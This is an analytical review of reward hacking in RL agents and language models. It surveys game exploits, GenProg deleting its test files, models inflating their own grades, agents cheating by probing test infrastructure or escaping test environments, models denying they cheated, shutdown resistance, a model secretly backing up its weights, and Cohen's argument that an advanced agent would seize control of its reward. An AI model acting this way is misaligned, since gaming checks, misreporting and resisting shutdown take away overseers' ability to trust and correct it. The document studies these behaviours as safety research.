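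A later test suggests that the curiosity bonus was responsible. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carries the television with it and can watch random noise at any time. The noise produced the largest bonuses for both curiosity methods tested, while the same learner without a curiosity bonus was unaffected.

Changing channels is a reward exploit, since it increases the agent's reward without helping it find the goal. But the agent hasn't settled down in the idle view's sense, because it earns its bonus by meeting things it can't yet predict, and the television keeps showing them. Even a perfect model of the maze couldn't predict a random channel, so the designer has to change the reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to 1991, along with an early remedy that rewards prediction errors only if they shrink over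 time.

### Exploits that carry over to other tasks

Some exploits are long sequences of moves that work in only one game, such as the jumps that triggered the blinking platforms in Q*bert. Others follow a simple rule that works almost anywhere, such as finding out how a program checks answers and then satisfying that check. Training on many tasks can strengthen the simple rule on each of them, but a long sequence only in its own game.

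Most of the Atari exploits are specific to one game, so they are weak evidence about what an agent with a general strategy for scoring well would do. But an exploit can carry over to many tasks and still be a habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped, without reasoning about how its work is scored.

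### Language models that repeat themselves

Language-model agents also loop, often for reasons largely unrelated to reward. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes the developers' finding that once its record of the game grew well beyond 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the agent tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans. The agent also searched for an item that doesn't exist in that version of the game. According to PC Gamer, its first complete run took over 813 hours, compared with about 26 for a human player. The repetition was a failure rather than an exploit, because it brought the agent no closer to finishing.

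In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured loops of this kind in agents that solve tasks by calling software tools. They counted a loop whenever an agent repeated an earlier call and got the same result. One agent that had to count clusters of online servers ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found. Across six models, 59.5 percent of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4 percent of runs without one.

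Forgetting explains part of this. When the researchers deleted the record of an agent's last call, the agent repeated that call 48.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent when the record was there. The loops may also be partly a symptom of being stuck. Extra training cut the share of tasks with loops from 57.3 to 6.1 percent in a small model, but its success rate only rose from 25.1 to 25.9 percent. In a larger model, success increased as loops decreased.

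A model can also loop within its own written reasoning. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, explain how imperfect learning can cause this. Suppose the texts that a model learns from take the right next step 70 percent of the time and start again 30 percent of the time. If the model can't tell which of five possible steps is right, it spreads the 70 percent evenly and gives each step 14 percent. Starting again is now its most likely choice, so a model that always picks the likeliest option will start again forever. In general, the model loops if

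p > (1 − p)/n

where p is the probability of starting again and n is the number of steps it can't tell apart. Picking options more randomly breaks the loop but doesn't teach the model the right step. These loops are failures too, since the model never reaches an answer.

Agents outside test environments have similar problems. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, a chat service and files got into long, wasteful conversational loops. They also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. Nothing suggests that these behaviors raised a score, so they also count as failures, but a process that never ends can use a lot of computing resources.

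In at least one recent case, repetition did raise a score. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality, and the system that scored its answers gave higher marks to those that mentioned such creatures. The model learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of its answers to train later models. The first model's habit was an exploit, though not in a game, but later models could pick it up by imitation, without any reward for mentioning goblins.

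### Where the reading fits less well

This view fits old trained policies better than it fits planners or current language models. Murphy's planner chose among predicted futures, so its pause was not a learned habit, though it may have been an error.

Turner points out that selecting for something doesn't always produce a system that pursues it. Evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, for example, but they mostly want other things. But if a system understands how its work is scored, doing whatever scores well will earn more reward than doing the task whenever the two differ, so training may well favour systems that pursue the score. Language models are also trained on text about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so that learning can strengthen ideas about reward they already have. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that the essay hadn't analysed this case.

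In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such ideas affect behaviour. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained some on invented documents which said that the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained other copies on documents that said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it.

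| Stage of training | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A fixed habit of finishing tasks would have produced similar figures in both columns. The late copies acted largely on what they believed the grader wanted, so the third reading doesn't describe them, at least on this test. The result comes from only unreleased versions of one model, and the trend was less consistent across the coding tests in the same study.

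OpenAI reported in March 2026 that o3 had also reasoned more about rewards and oversight as this training went on, including in games, and increasingly searched its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic from production models, reviewers confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.03 percent of model turns.

Even if a model acts on its beliefs about a grader, that doesn't show why it cares about the grader's verdict. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which a model could follow either the user's instruction or a hint about which answer would earn reward. Late in training it often followed the hint, even when the prompt warned that a human would review its reasoning. It ignored the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it wasn't just following any hint. It remains unclear whether the model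 valued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

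## What exploiting agents do when more actions are open to them

If the game agents paused and circled only because their controls offered nothing better, similar optimisers with more freedom should behave differently. GenProg, published in 2009, was an early, accidental test of this. It repairs faulty programs by evolutionary search and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a keynote talk by one of GenProg's creators, lists some of the ways this scoring went wrong.

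Some tests compared a program's output file with a file of correct output. GenProg produced a fix that deleted the file of correct output and output nothing, and the test function then awarded full marks. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers first saw only that many perfect solutions had suddenly appeared after several generations. When they inspected these programs by hand, they found that the programs were still broken and that one of them had deleted the files, which was enough to produce the perfect scores. This was reward tampering, because the deleted files were part of the mechanism that computed the score. Weimer doesn't say how often it happened.

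GenProg was no more sophisticated than Murphy's Tetris planner. It didn't look ahead and had no model of how its candidates were scored. But its candidates were programs that could delete files on the computer running them, while Murphy's planner could only press buttons. Even a crude search tampered with its own score when its actions allowed it, which is good evidence that the narrow controls in the games helped prevent such tampering there.

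Even programs with this much freedom sometimes stalled, because doing nothing could meet a test's conditions. To catch endless loops, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses no processor time. Other programs from the same system sent so many emails to developers that Amazon, which hosted the experiment, warned that they looked like spam.

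Weimer suggests checking every test to see whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. In an early trial, GenProg had to repair a web server with a security hole in the feature that accepts data from users. The five tests didn't use that feature, so GenProg removed it. Adding a sixth test was enough to get a good repair.

### Models that grade their own work

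In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting gave language models one extra action, which was to grade their own answer between 0 and 1 after answering a question. In one version of the experiment, that grade was the model's reward.

They first proved when controlling the reward in this way is the best policy. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that:

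- some action always produces a reward of 1, whatever the true state of the world
- actions that work on the task have an expected reward of at most r, which is less than 1
- the first action is available in every state.

An agent that always takes the controlling action gets 1 per step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If it instead works on the task for one step, earning r, and then maximizes its reward, it gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − r. If the task pays at most 0.2 per step, the agent therefore loses at least 0.8 in reward each time it works on the task. Working on the task is never the better choice at any discount factor, unlike in the boat race, where the choice between circling and finishing depended on the discount factor.

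The third condition makes the controlling action always available, which means nobody can ever repair the channel or switch the agent off, so the agent has no threat to guard against. The proof therefore explains why an agent would take control of its reward, but doesn't show whether it would defend that control.

Africa and Ting then trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds, under three conditions:

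| Condition | Did the model grade itself? | What set the reward | Average grade minus accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score | No grade |
| Honest | Yes | External score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

When Llama was rewarded with the grade it gave itself, its reward on summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was only about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. On film reviews, where a right answer is easier to recognise, self-grading models inflated their grades by only about 0.20.

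The honest condition separates the effect of controlling the reward from ordinary overconfidence. More than half of the inflation on summaries appeared even when a high grade earned no reward. Part of this may be due to the external score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary and is often low even for a good one. The rest of the inflation, about 0.37, is a cleaner measure of the effect of controlling the reward.

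Mistral still got about 75 percent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat task work and grade inflation as two sources of reward that add up, but correct answers earned no reward in this condition. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit sums and kept that ability through the training.

Of the language model experiments here, this one best isolates the effect of an added option. The honest and self-grading models had the same prompts and produced the same two outputs, and differed only in whether the grade was linked to the reward. When it was, the models exploited the link, but they had no other way to affect their reward and no way to affect anything else.

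### A more capable player with the same four moves

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, instead kept the set of actions small and changed the agent. They gave four language models text versions of the small grids that Leike and colleagues built in 2017. The models had the original four moves, and each episode ended after at most 50 steps. One grid was the boat race. In another, the agent has to water tomato plants but can also use a bucket that makes all the plants look watered, a simple form of tampering with its own observations.

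The average scores over 100 episodes were:

| Model | Boat race: reward | Boat race: hidden score | Tomatoes: reward | Tomatoes: hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

The hidden score measures what the designers wanted. On the tomato grid, three of the four models scored much higher on reward than on the hidden score, which is consistent with their using the bucket.

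In the boat race, GPT-5-mini sometimes fell into the familiar loop of stepping on and off one arrow tile. In one episode it started looping after step 36, wrote in its reasoning a few steps later that it had been going back and forth, and kept doing it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps instead.

GPT-5-mini may simply have been stuck, although its loop resembles that of the far less capable agent that steered the boat in the lagoon. The prompts described only the grid and the four moves, not the goal or the rewards. The loop was also a poor exploit, earning less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by driving laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, still well short of the Thinking version's score without that instruction.

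Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning. For each starting position, the method samples several episodes and strengthens the behaviour in those that earned more than the others. All four models learned to step back and forth. The two largest earned about 22 of a possible 25 points, while their hidden scores ended near zero. Before training, all four had done badly on both measures.

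Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure to explore, since the models found a rewarding habit at once and never tried a full lap. They are probably right, but a failure to explore can't be the whole explanation in the boat race, where laps earn no more than the loop. A bonus for more varied behaviour didn't help.

On another grid, small models learned to walk into water instead of looking for the goal, because water ended the episode and stopped the penalty of 1 point per step. Unlike the Tetris stall, this shortened the run.

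With only four moves available, models that can reason in words settled into much the same small routines as the networks of 2017, so greater capability alone did not lead to more ambitious exploits. This supports the view that agents repeat simple routines because few actions are open to them. However, it doesn't show whether these agents would have done more with more actions or had merely learned a habit.

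### Agents with files, tools and the internet

Current language-model agents usually have far more than four actions available. Çağatan and Zhao cite recent cases, including a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues in which some reasoning models exploited access to a chess game's files instead of just playing the game.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

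The scenarios span 11 environments, and cheating includes tampering with the scorer, undermining the purpose of a task and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. None of the game exploits could have caused this kind of harm, because nobody else depended on anything in the games.

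Very different patterns of cheating can produce the same average across scenarios. A model that always cheats in 2 of the 25 scenarios and never in the others averages 8 percent, as does a model that cheats 8 percent of the time in every scenario. The first might have learned a habit that only certain tasks trigger, while the second would cheat unpredictably in any scenario.

A larger action space can make more exploits possible, but how often an agent uses them depends heavily on the model. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 percent across models that all faced the same set of scenarios.

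Tests of hacking skills show similar results. In these tests, a model usually has to find a secret string, called a flag, to prove that it has broken into a system. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study in which the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 such tasks. Models searched the internet for published solutions, read flags from files belonging to the test infrastructure, and looked for information about the containers they were running in. With ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of successful runs involved cheating, and only one model never cheated. The average success rate was 41.5 percent, or 26.1 percent without counting the cheated runs as successes.

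The researchers then told the models not to cheat. In the strictest version, they also listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, though it rose in four models. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the infrastructure.

This shift might mean that agents look for another exploit when someone closes off the easiest one, but the shares could also change without any model probing more. Suppose 100 runs include 30 web searches and 5 probes, and a warning cuts each to 4. Probing then rises from a seventh of all cheating to half, even though there is less of it. If agents were replacing searches with probes, the number of probes would increase.

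*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports a more serious case from July 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation left their test environment and entered another company's systems to look for the answers.

### Getting a reward and keeping it

All of these exploits were ways to get a reward. On the protective view, an agent that already has its reward will also act to keep it. One way to distinguish getting a reward from protecting it is to check whether the act would still help the agent if nothing threatened the reward. Deleting the file of correct output or reading a flag from the test infrastructure would still have helped. Disabling a reset switch or hiding a copy of a rigged sensor would help only if somebody might otherwise take the reward away.

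An agent can therefore act destructively to get reward or quietly to keep it. GenProg's deletion of the target files was destructive, but it was a poor way to keep an advantage. With the files missing, the test function gave every other candidate full marks too, and a candidate in an evolutionary search benefits only by outscoring its competitors. GenProg also produced programs that used up memory until the operating system started killing processes at random. Sometimes it killed GenProg itself, and no candidate can score any further once the search ends.

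Whether guarding is worthwhile depends on how much reward is still to come. Suppose an agent has rigged its reward and gets 1 per step for the remaining H steps. After each step there is a probability p that someone repairs the mechanism, after which the agent gets nothing. The agent could instead spend the first step on making repair impossible, and then collect 1 on each of the other H − 1 steps. Without discounting, guarding is the better choice if

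H − 1 > (1 − (1 − p)ᴴ)/p

The right-hand side is the total an agent can expect if it doesn't guard the mechanism. With a 1 percent chance of repair per step and 100 steps left, guarding is worth 99 and not guarding about 63. With 10 steps left, guarding is worth 9 and not guarding about 9.6, so the agent should leave the mechanism unprotected. Guarding is the better choice when at least 15 steps are left. If the run ends as soon as the agent submits its answer, no steps are left and guarding is worth nothing.

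Tests in which the score depends on a submitted answer have a serious limitation. They can't distinguish an agent that would guard its reward fiercely from one that would be content to sit idle, because both submit the answer and stop. In the example from Gray Swan's tests, the agent that deleted the other team's file then finished without filing a report. That is consistent with an agent that settles down once it has what it wants, but any agent finishes when its task is over. Both views predict this behaviour, as they do for the boat in the lagoon.

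In the experiments that did continue after an exploit, the models had no action that could protect their reward. The self-grading models could earn reward in each of hundreds of rounds, but they could only give an answer and a grade. The training algorithm also adjusted them after each round using only that round's reward, so an action that protected later rewards would have earned no credit for doing so, even if one had been available. The boat-race models continued for up to 50 steps, but they could choose from only four moves.

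Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied what agents do when they get a new task, using six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

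So these agents kept trying to score after one success. But the researchers gave them the next problem, and cheating on it was a way to get another score, not to keep one they already had. Imitation also seems to explain part of the result, since most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. An agent aiming only for acceptance should have had little reason to copy a method that had just failed.

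The best candidate for an agent acting to keep a reward comes from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tested five leading models on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. If a model would have lost its score by admitting it, a denial after the exploit would be an easy way to protect that score. But a model might also falsely deny cheating because training has taught it to present its work favourably, or because it doesn't classify what it did as cheating. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could vary whether an admission affects the score and see whether the rate of denial changes.

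The evidence so far supports the narrow-action reading in one respect. Some agents used files, graders and other people's systems when these came within reach, and one that did so was a simple evolutionary search that wasn't especially capable. It is therefore hard to infer from the boat's small circle that exploiting agents generally keep to such a narrow range of behavior. But a supporter of the idle view can accept this and still expect an agent to stop once its reward is secure, since the Lebowski argument always allowed for some effort to get the reward. An experiment that could settle the disagreement has to leave the agent running with reward still to lose and give it a way to prevent the loss. The interruption grid in Leike and colleagues' suite does this on a small scale.

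## Whether an exploiting agent acts when its reward is threatened

The idle and protective views both predict that an agent whose reward is safe will collect it and do little else. If something is about to end the reward and the agent could prevent it, the idle view predicts that the agent will let it happen, while the protective view predicts that it will act, even if it loses something by doing so.

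The boat never had to choose whether to protect its reward, because no steering key could stop OpenAI from ending the run. Even when an agent can remove a threat, a good test has to compare its behaviour with and without the threat, because an agent that takes the protective action in both cases may just have a habit of pressing buttons.

### What removing a threat is worth

Permanent control over a reward of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − γ), as in the proof in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. Suppose instead that after every step there is a probability p that someone stops the agent for good. The agent then collects a later reward only if it is still running, and its prospects are worth

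1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The value of removing the risk is the difference between the two figures. With a risk of 1 percent per step:

| Discount factor | Value with the risk | Value without it | Worth of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 100 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 | 909 |

At γ = 0.99, the agent should give up as much as about 49.7 points for safety. If guarding instead means earning nothing for some number of steps, with the risk still present during them, the agent should accept up to 34 such steps. At γ = 0.5, it shouldn't accept even one.

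An agent's best policy is therefore to do nothing about the threat if it looks only a few steps ahead, if nobody is going to stop it, or if it has no way to prevent being stopped. An agent that does nothing in one of these situations may still guard its reward in another. Wei Dai's reply to the safety-valve argument uses the same calculation, which also helps explain why Redwood Research wanted an AI that cares about its score only within the current episode.

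The sign of the future reward also matters. Leike and colleagues point out that if shutdown means a return of zero, an agent can gain by preventing it when its expected future reward is positive, or by causing it when that reward is negative. It has neither incentive only if the expected reward is exactly zero. With −1 per step instead of 1, the agent in the table would get its highest return by being stopped as soon as possible. The small language models that walked into water to escape a step penalty had the same incentive.

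### The Tetris pause as protection

Among the game agents, Murphy's Tetris program came closest to facing a threat it could remove. The end of the game would have cut off further gains, and the program prevented that by pressing Start once. In the model's terms, it reduced p to zero with almost no effort. A supporter of the protective view can say that the program blocked the only threat it could.

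The pause in Tetris is also consistent with the idle view. It used no resources, harmed nobody and left the game standing still, which is how that view predicts an agent will keep what it has. Both views fit because guarding and doing nothing were the same action in this game. Their predictions would have differed only if the program had needed to do more than stop.

The same program's hockey game fits the view that such agents are idle a little less well, because the program avoided a loss there by making an opposing player disappear. Whether avoiding a loss affects anyone else seems to depend on which action happens to prevent it.

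Both descriptions probably attribute too much to the program, given how its scoring worked. The pause also did not protect against threats from outside the console.

### A blocked exploit in Road Runner

In two experiments from 2017, learning agents faced something closer to a threat. One used Road Runner, an Atari game in which the player flees a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and for knocking the coyote out. Learning agents were already known to exploit the game by dying on purpose. Dying at the right moment let them repeat part of Level 1, where they earned more than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

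In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent every death on Level 1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a new agent play, replaced any move that was about to be fatal with a safe one, and penalized the agent for trying it. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions, and the network took over as overseer.

At first the agent rarely died. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose because the agent had found a different way to die that the overseer didn't recognise. It was repeating Level 1 for points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the overseer's training data and retrained it. The rate fell from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no overseer.

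The agent in Saunders and colleagues' experiment had played under oversight from the beginning, so it had no established exploit to lose. It also had no way to disable the overseer. They describe it as searching at random for cases that the overseer would misjudge. Eventually the overseer failed to block a fatal move that earned points, and training reinforced that move. Blocking one exploit did not make the agent settle for honest play, but the experiment doesn't show that the agent acted against the overseer to protect its reward.

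An agent can also persist in a penalized action because it forgets the penalty. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues declared an area near the bottom of the screen off limits, although entering it earned nothing in the normal game. A trained agent still tried to enter about once every 80 episodes. When they switched off learning, the rate fell to about once every 330, and when they also made the agent always choose its most likely move, it stopped trying. They attribute the attempts to forgetting, since an agent that rarely makes a mistake gets few reminders of the penalty for it.

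### The button in the interruption grid

The other 2017 experiment, one of the small grids by Leike and colleagues, gave the agent a way to remove the threat. The agent has to cross a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On the way it must enter a cell that has a 50% chance of holding it in place until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can disable this mechanism by taking a detour to a button.

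Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour to the button adds 4. An agent that ignores the button earns 40 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −30. An agent that presses it earns 36 every time. The designers still wanted the agent to ignore the button, because the interruption represents people switching a robot off to prevent a collision.

The two algorithms they tested behaved differently. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored it and accepted the interruptions.

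Rainbow's behaviour depended on how it recorded its moves. It estimates the value of each move from a record of past moves and their results. When the interruption overrode a move, the tested version recorded the move that the environment carried out instead of the one Rainbow had chosen. Its estimate for continuing through the corridor therefore came only from the times when it got through, and the reward it lost when interrupted never entered that estimate. Earlier theory had predicted this behaviour, but Leike and colleagues had to change their program slightly to produce it.

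Both algorithms had learned to step back and forth in the boat-race grid, but an observer could not have told from those loops which one would learn to disable an off switch. This is probably the clearest evidence in the games literature that looping is a poor guide to whether an agent will protect its reward.

The result is still modest, because the researchers trained a separate network for each grid and the reward at risk in the warehouse came from doing the task, not from an exploit. A2C also experienced many interruptions in training, so pressing the button could be as much a learned routine as stepping on and off an arrow tile. The agent didn't need foresight to disable its own interruption mechanism, since ordinary training for reward was enough to produce this behavior.

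Researchers have since tried to train this tendency away. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes grid agents, built by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, that can press a button to make the game last longer. Their reward shrinks if they keep producing games of the same length, so they do best by choosing at random between shorter and longer games, and no longer gain anything by consistently avoiding an early end. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown.

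### Why an advanced agent might build a fortress

A2C had to experience interruptions before it learned to prevent them. Cohen and colleagues argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would work out for itself that it needed to protect its reward.

The paper's main example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses equally well: reward equals the number on the box, or the number the camera reads. To find out which is right, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, so it will conclude that reward depends on the camera's input and will then try to control that input.

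Cohen goes through the argument's six assumptions in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Roughly, they are:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intended.
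4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some plan for gaining control over its reward, and over anyone who might interfere, would work.
6. It would probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

According to Cohen, the third assumption fails for a chess program because "winning earns reward" is a much simpler theory than one about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates chess games. The fifth assumption fails for a boat whose only controls are steering keys. The argument therefore doesn't predict a fortress in any of the games, so the loops seen in them are not evidence against it.

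Cohen also considers an agent that sets its own reward to the maximum, as in the idle view. That would not be enough, because the agent would expect someone to shut it down the next day. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter write that the agent could always use more energy to lower the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or people damage the camera, so it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

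The small model supports the claim that the agent would reduce threats to its reward better than the claim that it would keep doing so without limit. At γ = 0.99, cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step is worth about 41 points. Another tenfold cut is worth 8, and the next is worth less than 1. If each cut reduced the agent's reward by 5 points, it would make two and stop. It would continue without limit only if there were no penalty for using resources, and Cohen says in the interview that it isn't clear how one would build such a penalty into an agent. Cohen also accepts that the argument fails for a sufficiently short-sighted agent, since one that cares only about its next five rewards can't use many of them for experiments.

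The argument is most open to challenge where it assumes that the agent chooses its actions to maximise reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* denies that training generally produces such agents. This is compatible with Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which says that agents optimal for average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if that were physically possible. The thesis is about optimal policies, and the essay questions whether training finds them.

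Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should try to do. The agent can then interfere with that observation, whatever the observation is called. Cohen also argues that an agent is unlikely to become far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to maximise it.

This is a good reply for agents that learn their goals as they go, but it is less convincing for a system whose goals were already fixed in training and that takes its tasks from written instructions. OpenAI's o3 is a difficult case for both sides, because it is unclear why it came to act on its beliefs about a grader.

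Another objection, from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is that showing power would help an agent achieve its goals doesn't show that the agent would seek it, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too. Similarly, an agent that would gain 49.7 points by removing a threat might leave it in place if removing it would hurt people and the agent considered that harm worse than losing the points. Cohen's agent has nothing to weigh against its reward, so the objection mainly concerns whether developers will build such an agent.

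If exploiting agents did act when their reward was threatened, testing for it would be difficult. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that such an agent would put off any tampering until it had a workable plan for taking over. An agent that leaves the guard button alone while researchers watch could therefore be harmless or waiting until it has such a plan.

### Threats to language models

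Language models are the most capable agents that researchers have tested in this way. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave models a task, then confronted them with a shutdown that would have interrupted it. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97 percent of the time, even when explicitly told not to. Surprisingly, they obeyed that instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

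These models did act against an interruption, as A2C did in the warehouse, but it is less clear that they were protecting themselves or a reward. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier test of this kind by Palisade Research, in which the command to shut down conflicts with the instruction to finish the task. It doesn't rule out self-preservation, but concludes that the set-up has too many confounding factors to be strong evidence for it. A model might have treated finishing the task as the more important instruction. One way to check would be to threaten a shutdown after the task is complete, when an agent that cares only about the task would have no reason to resist.

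A reward loop can even lead an agent to avoid shutdown. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a hypothetical designer who wants an agent to switch itself off and rewards it for each step towards doing so. The agent may then stay on indefinitely to keep collecting the reward, much as the bicycle earned points for approaching a goal that it never had to reach. This would look like self-preservation from outside, although the agent would not be trying to protect anything.

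Verbal threats seem to have little effect on how much a model cheats. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) let models play text games with access to files that contained planted exploits, such as a hidden copy of the solution. They told the models just to win, promised them reward for winning and punishment for losing, or warned them that they would be replaced if they lost. Cheating rates barely changed across the five models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less under pressure.

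An agent that valued its own survival and believed the threat of replacement should have cheated more. But the models may not have believed it, and with 30 runs per model at each level of pressure, a small effect would be hard to detect. Difficulty had a clearer effect, with most models cheating more on harder puzzles. So a lower chance of winning honestly seems to have influenced them more than the threat did.

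The two-player games in the same study test more directly what models do about a rival, since an opponent also threatens a player's reward. Models could read a file containing the opponent's instructions or write text that the opponent would see on every turn. Averaged over twelve models, they read the instructions in 17.5 percent of runs but tried to manipulate the opponent in only 3.8 percent. Seven models never tried, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31.4 percent of runs, so it would be risky to generalise from one model to all of them.

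In *harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in llms*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models to imitate examples of low-stakes exploits, each confined to a single reply. Although the exploits were harmless, the models went on to cheat in a longer chess game and sometimes gave harmful answers quite unlike their training examples. In one case, a model tried to avoid deletion by secretly making a backup copy of its weights. The models learned by imitation and had no stream of reward to protect, but they may have picked up a general idea of how a misbehaving AI acts.
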